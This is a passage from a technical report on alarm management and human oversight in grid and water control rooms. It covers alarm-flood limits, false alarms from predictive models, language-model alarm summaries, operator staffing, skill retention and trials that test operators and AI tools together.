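Two documents from the process industries give the usual guidance on how many alarms one operator can handle, and their figures are similar. ISA-18.2 is an American alarm management standard, and EEMUA 191 is a British guide from an association of industrial equipment users.

| Alarms for one operator | Guidance |
|---|---|
| One every 10 minutes, about 150 a day | Very likely acceptable |
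| Two every 10 minutes, about 300 a day | About the most an operator can manage |
| More than one a minute | Very likely unacceptable |
| More than 10 in 10 minutes | An alarm flood, which lasts until the rate falls below 5 in 10 minutes |

ISA-18.2 also suggests keeping alarm floods to less than 1% of the time, or about seven hours a month. Grid control rooms don't have to follow either document. The daily averages can mislead, because operators who can manage 150 alarms spread over a day can't manage that many in one stormy hour.

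An alarm flood usually starts with one fault that pushes many measurements past their limits. Kroposki's *Generative AI for Grid Operations* gives a grid example of 1,000 alarms an hour. That is about 167 every ten minutes, almost 17 times the flood threshold, and leaves the operator 3.6 seconds for each alarm. Fixed rules can reduce the number of alarms. For example, if a substation's data link fails, the software can show one alarm for the link instead of 200 for missing measurements.

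Designers can also remove alarms that don't require action. The Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* has companies consider whether their high-priority alarms give the operator the best chance of responding successfully. Human Reliability's *The Psychology Behind Alarm Response* describes a review tool that follows each critical alarm from the signal through diagnosis to the response. If the reviewers can't name a response, the message should appear on a status display without sounding an alarm.

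Colour-coding by priority is the most common aid. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) tested it in *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, where 92 people, mostly engineering students, handled faults in a simulated formaldehyde plant with 80 alarms. One group saw every alarm in white, while another saw them in red, orange or yellow according to priority. Both groups used the same paper procedures.

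In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) then compared 22 people from the first group with 23 from the second. Alarm priorities made little difference in the two scenarios with few alarms. In the third scenario, a cooling fault caused a flood of alarms, and participants had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes. Participants with priorities made fewer errors (p = 0.034) and kept the plant running longer (p = 0.002), but their settings were further from those in the procedure (p = 0.008).

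The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if priorities had no effect. Amazu and colleagues made 31 comparisons between these two groups, so one or two would probably fall below 0.05 by luck. The reduction in errors is therefore weak evidence by itself, while the longer running time is more convincing. Participants clearly preferred having priorities. In the flood, they rated the help in telling important alarms apart at 4.1 out of 5 with colours and 2.2 without.

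The observers' notes help explain the difference. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety*, report that participants without alarm priorities used trial and error to choose which alarm to work on. They also say that this group acknowledged more alarms than the others, but the paper's later statistics show the reverse in two of the three scenarios. During the alarm flood, a supervisor told participants to concentrate on the reactor alarm, but none of them managed to ignore the other alarms. Trained operators might have done better, but a control room shouldn't rely on a spoken instruction to make up for a crowded alarm list.

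### Why most warnings of a rare event are false

Predicted trouble needs its own check, because a model can be accurate and still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a machine-learning model checks every five minutes whether a line is about to overload. An overload is really coming in one of every 1,000 intervals. The model catches 95% of those and gives a false alarm in 2% of the others. With 288 intervals in a day:

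real alarms = 288 × 0.001 × 0.95 = 0.27 a day

false alarms = 288 × 0.999 × 0.02 = 5.75 a day

share that are real = 0.27 / (0.27 + 5.75) = 4.5%

The operator gets about six alarms a day, and about 21 of every 22 are false. If the alarms are independent, there is a 40% chance that the first 20 are all false, and by then many operators would reasonably have stopped taking them seriously. This alarm rate would pass a check based on ISA-18.2, because six a day is only 4% of the acceptable rate. But if the same model monitored 50 such lines, it would produce about 300 alarms a day, the most one operator can manage.

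Models like this usually produce a risk score, and the designers choose the score at which the alarm sounds. A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but more missed overloads. The table shows this trade-off under the assumption that the scores are normally distributed, with the same spread before overloads as at other times.

| False-alarm rate | Overloads caught | Alarms a day | Share that are real | Overloads missed in 100 days |
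|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 98% | 14.7 | 2% | 0.6 |
| 2% | 95% | 6.0 | 4.5% | 1.4 |
| 0.5% | 87% | 1.7 | 15% | 3.8 |
| 0.1% | 73% | 0.5 | 42% | 7.8 |

Lowering the false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.5% avoids about 430 false alarms in 100 days but misses 2.3 more overloads, which is about 185 fewer false alarms for each extra miss. If each false alarm takes five minutes to check, keeping the 2% rate means 15 hours of work for every additional overload caught. That work is worthwhile if nothing else would reveal the overload in time, but mostly wasted if contingency analysis would find it a few minutes later, with enough time left to act. Lowering the rate from 0.5% to 0.1% saves only about two and a half hours per extra miss, which would be hard to justify on an important line.

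Designers can also use two thresholds, so that an alarm sounds only at the stricter one and weaker warnings appear silently on a list that the operator checks when there is time. They could also require two warnings in a row before an alarm sounds. If false alarms were independent, this would cut them from almost six a day to about one every nine days. But the same wrong forecast often feeds several runs, so the improvement would be smaller. Real warnings would also arrive five minutes later.

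The chance that an alarm is real also depends on conditions. On a hot afternoon with a parallel line out of service, an overload might be coming in one interval out of 50. With the same model and threshold, 49% of the alarms would then be real. It would therefore help if the alarm also showed the operator an estimated probability of overload that accounts for the day's conditions.

Scoring these alarms is difficult because operators prevent some of the overloads. If an operator responds to a correct warning by lowering a plant's output, the line never overloads and a simple log records a false alarm. To score the warning properly, a reviewer has to recalculate the power flows without the operator's action. Otherwise, the model appears less accurate as operators prevent more of the overloads it predicts, and retraining it on that log could teach it to stop giving useful warnings.

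### Alarms for an unreliable tool

NERC's rules already cover some signs that a tool has become unreliable. Grid organisations must have criteria for judging the quality of their real-time data and must show that quality to operators. NERC's examples of bad data include values outside a set range, values that haven't updated in time and values entered by hand in place of measurements. For analysis tools, the examples include a failure to reach a solution and a mismatch with measurements. These rules cover the data and analysis that organisations use to monitor and assess the grid, so a learned forecast of tomorrow's demand may fall outside them, although the same approach would work for it.

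The limits in this table are examples. Each control room would have to set its own from past data.

| Alarm | Example of a test | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Stale data | No update for three scans, or no change at all for ten minutes | A second meter or a hand-entered reading, or else a simpler tool that doesn't need the input |
| Input outside the training range | Colder than any day in the training data | A similar-day forecast with extra reserve |
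| Growing error | Average error over 24 hours above 370 MW | A named standby model |
| Disagreement between models | A wider gap than on 99% of past days | Enough reserve for the more dangerous forecast until the operator knows the reason |
| Optimiser finds no solution | The limits conflict or the calculation runs out of time | The last accepted instructions if contingency analysis shows they are safe, then manual dispatch |

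The stale-data alarm needs both tests because a failed instrument can keep sending the same number with a new time stamp. FirstEnergy's flat-lined charts would have passed a check on whether a value was present. But some values do stay constant, such as the output of a plant that is switched off, so designers have to decide which inputs they expect to vary.

To catch conditions outside the training range, an alarm should measure how far the whole set of inputs is from the nearest examples in the training data. Checking each input separately can miss new combinations. For example, the training data may include temperatures of −12°C and evenings with no wind, but never both together. The alarm means that nobody knows how the model performs in those conditions. The forecast may still be right, so the operator should compare it with other forecasts before discarding it.

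Error can grow too slowly for anyone to notice it hour by hour. In the earlier example, the load forecast's error had a standard deviation of 600 MW, so a 400 MW miss in a single hour is ordinary. But if the hourly errors were independent, their average over 24 hours would have a standard deviation of 600 / √24, or about 122 MW. An average miss of 400 MW is more than three times that and would set off the alarm. Real errors tend to persist from one hour to the next, so the limit should come from past data and not from this formula alone.

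When models disagree, operators can't tell from the size of the gap which one is wrong. Which forecast points to the greater danger also depends on the situation. High demand threatens a grid that is short of generation, but on a sunny holiday with too much generation, the danger can be low demand. At a treatment plant, the operator could use the forecast that calls for more disinfectant while waiting for a hand sample.

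An optimiser can fail to find a solution either because the physical system is in trouble or because the tool has bad data. In the first dispatch example, plant A is limited to 600 MW and plant B can supply 500. If the net load really is 1,150 MW, no dispatch can meet it, and the operator has to find another 50 MW. If the net load is really 1,050 MW and a wrong meter reading has raised the figure to 1,150, the operator has to correct the input. The alarm should therefore name the limit that can't be met and the inputs behind it. Some optimisers always return an answer because they can break a limit at a very high penalty price. For these, the alarm has to sound when they break a limit.

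A calculation that won't solve can also be a sign that the model doesn't match the system. MISO's state estimator failed in 2003 because its model still included a line that had tripped. A system engineer suspected that line, but an operator mistakenly said it was in service, and they worked on that assumption for about 20 minutes before calling PJM to check. When a tool won't solve, operators should confirm the status of recently changed equipment with its owner before adjusting the software.

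These alarms can add to an alarm flood. Within the same hour, a severe cold front could take the load model outside its training range, make it disagree with other models and increase its error. The operator needs one alarm, "load forecast unreliable", with the reasons listed underneath. A tool in automatic mode should switch to its fallback without waiting for an operator, just as a major alarm shuts down an unattended water plant.

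### Alarm summaries from language models

Language models can also help operators handle alarm floods by condensing hundreds of alarms into a few sentences. The National Laboratory of the Rockies, a US government laboratory, is developing one such tool, the SCADA Enhanced Alarm Intelligence Tool (SEA-IT), which combines a language model with an alarm database, operating instructions and simulation tools. It runs on local computers because, according to the laboratory, grid security rules don't currently allow cloud services.

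In an example from Kroposki, an operator asks SEA-IT to check the alarms and run simulations during a disturbance. The tool reports that lines at many substations are down and no measurements are coming in, and it offers to restart the data link. It then reports overloaded lines and falling frequency, and offers to rerun the power-flow calculation and change the output of power stations. The operator must answer yes or no to each action, so this is approval mode. Finally, the tool warns of a possible energy emergency and brings up the relevant NERC procedure.

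The example mixes all three kinds of alarm, and the order in which the operator deals with them matters. If no measurements are coming in, the lines may still be in service, with only the data link down. The reported overloads could then come from old data. The operator should check which measurements are current before changing any plant's output. To help with this, the summary should mark each conclusion that depends on missing data.

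No published evidence yet shows that SEA-IT helps operators. Neither Kroposki nor Choi (2026) reports a trial with operators in *Control Room of the Future*. Choi, who leads the engineering work, lists several obstacles: confidentiality agreements keep grid data out of training, extreme events may be unlike anything in a model's training data, and a language model produces probable answers that may not obey the physical laws governing the grid. In *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations*, Choi, Jain and colleagues (2024) also warn that such models can generate false information, and call for rigorous testing and human oversight.

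The closest evidence from people comes from the formaldehyde experiment, where another group received advice from an AI system that combined a probabilistic model with reinforcement learning and was not a language model. Amazu and colleagues observed that several participants didn't notice the advice at first, many preferred the written procedures, and some used the AI only when they were short of time. Participants stopped using the AI when its advice seemed to conflict with the procedures. Operators could also stop using a summary tool if its wording doesn't match the control room's procedures.

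Leaving something out of a summary is probably more dangerous than getting a detail wrong, because the operator can't see what is missing. Suppose 990 of 1,000 alarms come from an area that a storm has already blacked out, and ten come from an overheating transformer elsewhere. A summary could describe the storm damage perfectly and omit the transformer, which is the one thing the operator could still save. To prevent this, a fixed rule should keep the highest-priority alarms on the screen whatever the language model produces. The tool should also link each sentence of the summary to the alarms it is based on, and separately list any alarms the summary doesn't cover.

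## Staffing, training and keeping manual skill

An alarm that signals operators to stop relying on a tool is useful only if enough of them are on shift to do the tool's work and they still know how. When a tool works well for months, managers may cut staff because they see spare time in the control room, and operators may lose practice.

### Sizing the crew for the hour when the tool fails

A week has 168 hours, so staffing one seat around the clock takes 168 / 40 = 4.2 people working 40 hours each. If a fifth of their time goes to leave and training, each can cover 32 hours, and the seat takes 168 / 32 = 5.25 people. A half-hour overlap at each of three daily handovers adds 10.5 hours a week and brings the total to about 5.6 people.

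A control room needs enough employees to fill each seat, and the number of seats should depend on the worst credible hour without the tool. The table gives an example for an invented dispatch desk where each manual instruction takes 90 seconds and each person can do 45 minutes of work in an hour.

| | Ordinary hour, tool working | Storm, tool lost | Storm, tool lost, large units only |
|---|---|---|---|
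| Manual instructions | 10 | 120 | 40 |
| Time to send them | 15 min | 180 min | 60 min |
| Calls and security checks | 60 min | 90 min | 90 min |
| People needed | 2 | 6 | 4 |

Keeping four extra people in the room around the clock would take 21 more employees (4 × 5.25), which would be hard to justify for an event this rare. In the cheaper plan in the last column, operators fall back on a few large power stations, so they send a third as many instructions and need only two extra people, who could be support engineers already on shift. Dispatch costs more while the tool is out. Staff on call at home would be little help, because the worst hour could be over before they arrived.

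A storm can push a learned model outside its training range or cut off its data, so planners should be careful about treating storms and tool failures as independent. If severe storms take up 1% of hours and the tool is unavailable for 1% of hours, independence implies about one hour of overlap a year. If the tool fails in a tenth of storm hours, the overlap is about nine hours a year.

### Finding time to check recommendations

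A crew that is large enough to work without the tool may still be too small to check everything the tool proposes. The time needed is simple to estimate:

review time per hour = recommendations per hour × seconds needed to check each one

NESO's control room took more than 200,000 balancing actions in June 2026, according to Dyke, an average of about 278 an hour across the whole room. Checking each for 30 seconds would take 2.3 hours of staff time every hour, and checking each for two minutes would occupy more than nine people full time. The count includes actions that engineers chose themselves, so it overstates the number of recommendations to review, but the busiest hours have more actions than the average.

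In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which still shapes research on control rooms, Bainbridge pointed out that a computer can weigh more factors than a person, and do so faster. The operator therefore can't check in real time that the computer is following its rules correctly, and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable.

Grouping instructions makes that judgement feasible. Suppose a tool proposes 40 instructions every five minutes, and the engineer spends two minutes on each set. This takes 24 minutes an hour but leaves only three seconds for each instruction, so the screen has to show the effect of the whole set, such as the total change in output and the lines it would load most heavily, and highlight the few instructions that look unusual.

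Routine instructions that stay within fixed limits can go through without individual review. If nine in ten of the 278 hourly actions fall within the limits, about 28 remain, and checking each for 30 seconds takes 14 minutes an hour. The total change in each area needs a limit as well as the size of each instruction, because 50 batteries that each change by 10 MW can together shift 500 MW.

Some instructions will pass the limits and still be wrong. A reviewer can look for these afterwards in a random sample. If 1% of instructions are bad, a sample of 300, or about ten a day for a month, has a 95% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If only 0.1% are bad, the sample has to be about 3,000 for the same chance. Sampling is therefore good at finding faults that recur often, but a limit or an attentive engineer has to stop a rare and dangerous instruction.

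### Habit and extra duties

NERC's 2024 white paper gives two warnings relevant to these budgets. Operators who accept one recommendation after another can start to accept them out of habit, and managers may fill the time a tool saves with new duties.

The habit is easy to understand. An engineer who approves 12 sets an hour approves 96 in an eight-hour shift. If one set in 500 is bad, a bad one turns up about every five shifts, so on most shifts careful checking finds nothing. Requiring an extra click to confirm each set probably won't help much. Plants used to make operators write down readings to keep them attentive, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

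Deliberate errors belong in a simulator rather than in the tool's live output. Bainbridge advised against raising the failure rate artificially, because operators would stop trusting the system. On a grid, a deliberate error in live output would also be dangerous if someone missed it.

The second warning matters for crew size. Suppose an operator has 50 minutes of work an hour and a tool does 20 minutes of it. A manager then adds 20 minutes of outage paperwork, which brings the operator's total back to 50. When the tool fails, the operator has 70 minutes of work to do in an hour, compared with 50 before the tool arrived. Managers should redo the worst-hour calculation whenever they add a duty, and mark the duties that operators may drop without asking.

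### What certification and training rules require

No NERC staffing or training standard sets a minimum crew. The current certification standard, PER-003-2 (*Operating Personnel Credentials*), requires grid organisations to staff each real-time operating position with someone who holds a valid NERC certificate for that kind of work. Each organisation draws up its own list of positions, so the standard would not stop a company from merging two desks after buying a tool, as long as the person at the remaining desk had the right certificate.

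Staff without a certificate may do reliability-related tasks only under the direct supervision of a certified operator at that position, who keeps ultimate responsibility. Support engineers who would step in during an emergency therefore need certificates, or a certified operator will have to spend time supervising them. The standard lists eight areas of competence for reliability coordinators, five for transmission operators and four for balancing authorities, none of which covers supervising automated tools.

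NERC once had a staffing standard that applied only to reliability coordinators and required each to have "adequately trained and NERC-certified" operators on duty at all hours. A review team argued in NERC's *Periodic Review Template* (2016) that the standard was redundant, since a coordinator can't meet other duties, such as assessing the grid at least every 30 minutes, without operating around the clock. Electric Reliability Law Blog's *FERC Approves Reliability Standard PER-003-2* (2018) reported that FERC approved the standard's retirement on 21 November 2018. The 30-minute requirement does mean that someone must always be on duty, but it doesn't specify how many operators are enough, and neither did the retired standard.

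NERC's *Operations Personnel Training* standard, PER-005-2, is more relevant to new tools. Each organisation must list its real-time reliability tasks, train staff on them and review the list every calendar year. It must also verify at least once that each operator can perform each assigned task, and verify this again within six months when a task is added or changed. Organisations responsible for certain critical operating limits must also give operators emergency training on a simulator or similar technology. In a 2024 filing, FERC treated both PER-003-2 and PER-005-2 as the versions in use.

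These requirements leave two gaps. If a tool changes how operators dispatch plants, they could work with it for almost six months before anyone has to verify that they can do the changed task. Because one verification is enough for a task that hasn't changed, an operator who showed in 2020 that they could dispatch by hand might never have to show it again. A utility can close the second gap by listing "dispatch with the optimiser unavailable" as a separate task and testing it every year.

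An earlier version of the staffing standard, NERC's *Reliability Coordination* (2006), required each reliability coordinator's operators to complete at least five days a year of training and drills with realistic simulations. PER-005-2 replaced fixed amounts with training based on each organisation's task list. This suits organisations with different risks, but auditors have no minimum to enforce when a company decides that its operators need very little practice.

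Nuclear control rooms have stricter rules, and Gan and Gan (2026) summarise the American ones in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*. To stay active, a licensed reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter. Operators who work fewer must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning, and every licence holder takes an operating test each year. A grid version would need to count hours of manual dispatch, because an operator could meet a shift-based rule by watching an optimiser for seven shifts without dispatching anything by hand.

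American states license water operators individually and usually match the grade of licence to the size and complexity of the plant. Some states, including Florida and Massachusetts, also regulate attendance, which NERC's standards don't. Operators typically need continuing education to renew a licence, but they can complete a course without having set a chemical dose by hand for years.

Water utilities also risk losing knowledge that operator licences don't record. *Bridging the Knowledge Gap* describes how experienced staff have traditionally passed on their knowledge of process control informally, a practice that retirements now threaten. If a utility installs a dosing tool just as these staff leave, their successors may never learn to run the plant without it.

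### What happens to skills that operators stop using

Bainbridge foresaw this problem in 1983, when automated plants relied on former manual operators whose skills later generations could not be expected to have. She also argued that even experienced operators may perform like novices after a long period of monitoring, making a process swing around its target instead of moving it smoothly to a new level with few actions. Operators are also likely to take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual.

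Bainbridge treated knowing the current state of the plant as a separate problem. Manual operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to take over suddenly doesn't have that time and must act on very little information. Practice alone won't solve this, because even a highly skilled dispatcher can lose track of what the system is doing on a particular evening.

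The paper draws on earlier studies of process plants and aircraft and doesn't report a new experiment. Later experiments support its argument about skill, though most of them tested students.

The most direct test used advanced process control, software (typically an optimiser) that adjusts many of a plant's controllers at once. James Henry at Lamar University trained engineering students for about three weeks to run a simulated distillation column, then had them supervise it with the software on. Dave Strobhar, who founded the centre that commissioned the study, describes the results in *Study Reveals Advanced Process Control Can Degrade Operator Skills* (Chemical Processing, 2023). The students lost about 10% of their skill after one week. After two weeks, their accuracy had fallen from about 60% to 30%, and it stayed there however long the software remained on.

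Strobhar expects working operators to do better but to show the same pattern. But the pattern may differ, because someone with three weeks of training probably forgets faster than someone with ten years of experience. The interview doesn't give the number of students. The study is a good reason to measure operators' skill within weeks of switching on a tool, but it doesn't show that they need practice every fortnight.

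The evidence on how to slow skill loss is stronger. In *Is there one best way to support skill retention?*, Frank and Kluge (2018) ran three experiments with 240 engineering students, who learned to start up a simulated wastewater plant in a set order and under time pressure. A week later, some of them had a refresher of about half an hour, in which they practised the start-up, took a skill test, or rehearsed the steps in their heads or on paper. A week after that, everyone had to start the plant without help. The refreshers reduced mistakes in all three experiments, and practice helped most. Carrying out the takeover procedure is therefore likely to preserve operators' skill much better than reading it once a quarter.

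Field results from the chemical industry agree, though the studies were small. *What should I do now?* (Vogel, Conein and colleagues, 2025) reports that 24 trainee technicians made fewer errors and responded faster in emergency scenarios after a short refresher in virtual reality. In a second study, 45 people practised teamwork through a game on the job. The paper also notes that the chemical industry has no standard for refresher training comparable to those in aviation and shipping.

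Direct evidence from grid control rooms comes mostly from people's accounts of their work. *Being in Control* (Svensson, 2025) used interviews and a questionnaire, focusing on transmission grid operators. Operators reported that a more volatile grid had shifted their work from monitoring towards action, and the study found that people expect automation to make it more passive again. Operators wanted more automation because of the grid's complexity, but their experience with earlier tools made them unsure whether new ones would work. Svensson concludes that operators need recurrent training to remain able to operate manually.

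Automation can deprive operators of practice, as the Nordic countries illustrate. Their system operators have activated some reserves mainly by telephone and are automating this. A control room operator who makes these calls every day knows whom to ring and how fast each plant responds. After a few years of automatic activation, the same operator may have to make dozens of calls in an hour during a rare emergency, with little recent practice.

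Studies of other professions have larger samples, but the work differs from that of a control room. Gan and Gan cite a simulator study in which airline pilots who relied on automation kept their hand-control skills better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires. In another study, of 126 pilots, recent practice predicted performance on a manual approach better than total experience did. The first finding is worrying for control rooms, because taking over there is almost entirely mental work.

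The best-known field result on skill loss involving machine learning comes from medicine. After doctors began using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies, they found growths in 22.4% of the procedures they did without it, down from 28.4% before. This is weak evidence of skill loss even among doctors. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, a 2026 review, points out that the study covered only nineteen doctors, that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and that other measures of detection did not fall significantly.

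Gan and Gan model why an organisation might let skill decline on purpose. The better an automated checker works, the less extra human skill adds while it is running, so the cheapest plan includes less practice. In their example, an organisation detects 99.3% of errors with the best checker and 86.8% with the worst. But when the checker first fails, the organisation that had the best one detects only 21.5% on its own, while the one that had the worst detects 75%. These figures come from the model's assumptions, not observations, and different assumptions would change the gap. The incentive is still realistic, particularly for a manager who pays for practice every month but almost never for a tool failure.

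A promise to retrain people after a failure is inadequate because their skill keeps declining until the training takes effect. Suppose operators lose 10% of their skill each period and new training takes four periods to have an effect. Three rounds of loss occur first, so the organisation has to start with 1 / 0.9³ = 1.37 times the skill it needs.

### A training cycle

The table sets out a cycle that a control room could start with. The intervals are judgements, because no study has established the right ones for grid or water operators. Medical research is a rough guide at best. *Evidence for recency of practice standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia* reports that some emergency skills decline four to six months after training, while others last a year.

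| When | What operators do | Time for each operator |
|---|---|---|
| Every handover | Discuss the tool's recent errors and current mode | 5 minutes |
| About once a week | Work without the tool's recommendations | 1 hour on a grid, a full shift at some treatment plants |
| Every quarter | Handle a wrong or missing tool in a simulator | 4 hours |
| Every year | Run the worst credible hour in a simulator with the planned crew | 8 hours |

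The simulator sessions take 24 hours a year, or just over 1% of working time at 40 hours a week. In some sessions the tool should be plausibly wrong, for example by forecasting demand 1,500 MW too low on a cold evening. In others it should stop without warning while its last output stays on the screen. The instructor should also include sessions where the tool is right and a meter is wrong, because operators who see only bad recommendations will learn to reject them all.

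According to Bainbridge, a very primitive simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but fast and accurate reactions require a realistic one. Operators who have to recognise a fault from a trend, such as a forecast error that grows over several hours, need a simulator that shows changes over time. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge recommended teaching general strategies. In a control room, that could mean teaching operators to check which measurements are current before acting on any of them.

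Manual practice on the real system is harder to arrange because it costs money. Some chemical plants have switched off their process control software for a week at a time, which Strobhar calls very expensive training. He suggests that an hour each shift might work better, but says there is no data on it yet. Bainbridge similarly proposed a short period of hands-on control.

NESO's skip figures allow a rough estimate of what manual practice would cost on a grid. They imply that NESO spent about £113,000 an hour on energy balancing in the mechanism in 2025. If dispatching by hand raised that by 5%, which is a guess, each manual hour would add about £5,700, and one such hour a day would add about £2.1 million a year. If about five people shared a seat, each would get a turn about every five days. The shift manager should schedule these hours for times when the grid has capacity to spare, keep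 the tool running in shadow mode and end the exercise if conditions get worse.

Another method is to hide the tool's recommendation until the operator has decided what to do, then show both. The control room can still use the tool's answer if it is better, so the practice takes only the operator's time. Operators also learn where their decisions tend to differ from the tool's recommendations. The method suits dispatch and pump schedules, where operators have a few minutes to think.

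An hour of manual practice is too short for some water treatment. In the coagulant example, an operator who set the dose for one hour would hand control back three hours before seeing the result. Operators there need to practise for a whole shift, with the usual dose limits still in force. Setting motorway speed limits manually isn't realistic, so traffic operators should practise switching to the older rule-based algorithm and checking on camera that the signs make sense.

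The handover briefing should be specific enough to change what the next operator does. For example, "The load forecast was about 400 MW too low on each of the past three evenings, nobody has found the cause, and an adjustment is in place until eight o'clock" is more useful than "The forecast has been poor." The outgoing operator should also mention any tool that has changed version or switched to its fallback. If the tool made no notable errors, the briefing can take ten seconds.

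*The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) applies Bainbridge's idea of irony, a solution that makes the problem worse, to training and procedures as well as automation. Bainbridge gave an example in 1983, when she noted that companies train operators to follow instructions and then put them in the control room to provide intelligence. Managers can also use a full training record to justify keeping a confusing screen or an understaffed night shift. If a well-trained crew still can't get through the worst credible hour in the simulator, the utility needs more people, a simpler fallback or a tool that does less of the work.

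## Testing operators and tools together

Operators who can manage a storm without their tool may still accept a bad recommendation from it on a quiet afternoon. Testing the tool or the operators alone won't reveal this, so a control room has to test them together. The trial can have four stages, each with results that would stop the trial.

| Stage | What staff learn | Example of a result that stops the trial |
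|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | How often the tool is wrong | A recommendation that would have overloaded a line, for a reason nobody can find |
| Simulator trials with planted faults | Whether operators catch wrong recommendations and keep sound ones | Operators miss five or more of 20 faults |
| Limited live use | Whether operators do as well in real work | An accepted recommendation fails contingency analysis when staff check it afterwards |
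| Continued scoring | Whether the results last | Operators catch clearly fewer faults than in the original trial |

The limits are examples, and staff should write down their own before the trial starts, because managers who have already paid for a tool may excuse a bad result. Stopping in either of the first two stages means only that the tool does not move to the next stage, while stopping in either of the last two means returning it to shadow running until staff have found and fixed the cause.

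### Shadow running

In shadow running, staff save the tool's recommendations but hide them from the operators on shift. Operators who saw the recommendations might follow them, and staff could then no longer compare the tool's recommendations with independent decisions. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) describes the same arrangement in medicine, where a "silently deployed" tool records what it would have recommended while doctors decide without it.

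When the tool and the operator disagree, reviewers should run both decisions through contingency analysis and compare the costs, rather than assume that the operator was right. They should also check a random sample of cases where the two agreed, because an operator and a tool that rely on the same faulty meter can make the same mistake.

Shadow running can hide errors that build up over several hours. Suppose a dispatch optimiser tends to discharge batteries too early in the afternoon. In live use, the batteries would be empty by the evening peak. In shadow running, the optimiser restarts every five minutes from the real state of the grid, where operators have kept the batteries full, so each recommendation looks harmless. To find this fault, staff have to simulate whole days in which the effects of the tool's earlier decisions carry forward.

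The number of recommendations also exaggerates the amount of evidence. A tool that runs every five minutes produces 72 recommendations during a six-hour storm, but they all depend on much the same weather forecast, so handling the storm well is closer to one success than to 72. A report on shadow running should give the number of storms, holidays and major outages covered, as well as the number of recommendations.

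### Planting faults in a simulator

A seeded fault is an error that trainers plant in a simulated tool to see whether operators catch it. Some faults should be wrong recommendations, such as discharging a battery behind a line that is already full. Others should be omissions, such as a missing warning about an overload that the meters show. As in training, operators also need to see sound recommendations, including some that look odd.

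Suppose operators catch 18 of 20 seeded faults, or 90%. The 95% confidence interval for their true detection rate runs from about 68% to 99%. A crew that catches 68% of faults in the long run would still catch 18 or more out of 20 about 2.5% of the time, and a crew that catches 99% would catch 18 or fewer about as rarely. If operators caught 180 of 200 faults, the interval would narrow to about 85% to 94%.

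Twenty faults are still enough for a rough stopping rule. If the rule is to stop when operators miss five or more, a crew that really catches 90% of faults will fail by chance about 4% of the time, and a crew that catches only 70% will pass about 24% of the time. These figures assume that each fault is an independent test. If four operators face five faults each, one who has misunderstood the tool may miss all five for the same reason.

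Trainers also have to decide how often faults appear. Operators who meet a fault in every tenth recommendation will soon expect them and check more carefully than they would at work. At 12 recommendations an hour, a trial with 20 faults takes about 17 hours if one recommendation in 10 is wrong. If one in 100 is wrong, the same trial takes about 167 hours, or 21 eight-hour shifts. A control room could use the short trial to compare screen designs, then add a few long sessions with a single fault to see how much performance drops when operators aren't expecting one.

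### What studies with grid operators have tested

Four recent studies involved people from real or simulated grid control rooms, but none included planted faults in a tool's recommendations. The studies are therefore better evidence of whether people can use a tool than of whether they can catch its mistakes.

The tool closest to daily use is GridOptions, an advisory system at TenneT, the Dutch transmission system operator. It checks for line overloads up to 24 hours ahead and proposes several ways to switch substation equipment to relieve them. It searches for plans that score well on several goals and differ from one another, so it is an optimiser, although TenneT describes it as AI-based.

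*User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) reports a test with all eight of the senior operators who used the tool. Each worked through 11 small tasks in the control room. Four completed everything without help, two needed help only with the substation drawings, and two asked for help more often, but nobody failed a task. The group averaged 69 out of 100 on a questionnaire about trust in AI tools.

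Three of the eight then did some broader tasks and gave the tool an average usability score of 92 out of 100. The researchers had picked two of the three because they had done best in the first round, so that unfamiliarity with the tool wouldn't affect the results. That makes sense for studying how skilled users work, but it probably raised the usability score. The workload score was 0 out of 100, which suggests that the tasks were too easy to show how operators would use the tool under pressure.

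All the current users took part, so the study is a good record of what they could do and what they thought in 2025, but it is weaker evidence about anyone else. Even if the eight were a random sample of future users, no failures among them would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 31%. Viebahn and colleagues also note that they never tested a situation where the tool gave a poor solution. The study therefore can't show whether offering several options helps operators avoid a bad one, which is one of the main reasons for the design.

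TenneT and Delft University of Technology have since worked on a version in which operators can steer the search. *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026) describes three ways for the operator and the tool to work together. After a sudden outage, the operator limits the search to one region and asks for a single plan within five minutes. For problems later in the day, the operator fixes one substation's layout and has the tool build further steps around it. For the next day, the operator compares plans under different weather forecasts and looks for a plan that works under more than one forecast.

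The design came from two sessions in which operators explained their reasoning aloud as they worked. Koster and colleagues don't say how many operators took part, and they report no user test of their prototype screen. The paper is useful for deciding what to build, but it provides no evidence that operators make better decisions with this design.

Steering could even make errors harder to catch. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) describes "customisation bias", in which people trust a tool's output too much because they feel it reflects their own input. An operator who has fixed two substations and chosen the region may feel the plan is partly their own. A trial of the new version should therefore include faults that appear after the operator has set the limits.

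Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory tested a machine-learning tool that recommends how to prevent the overloads and voltage problems that contingency analysis predicts. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (2022) reports a pilot with one participant, who solved seven scenarios on a simulated grid with and without the tool's recommendations. The researchers recorded the participant's heart rate, the time taken, the changes made to the grid and any limits still violated at the end.

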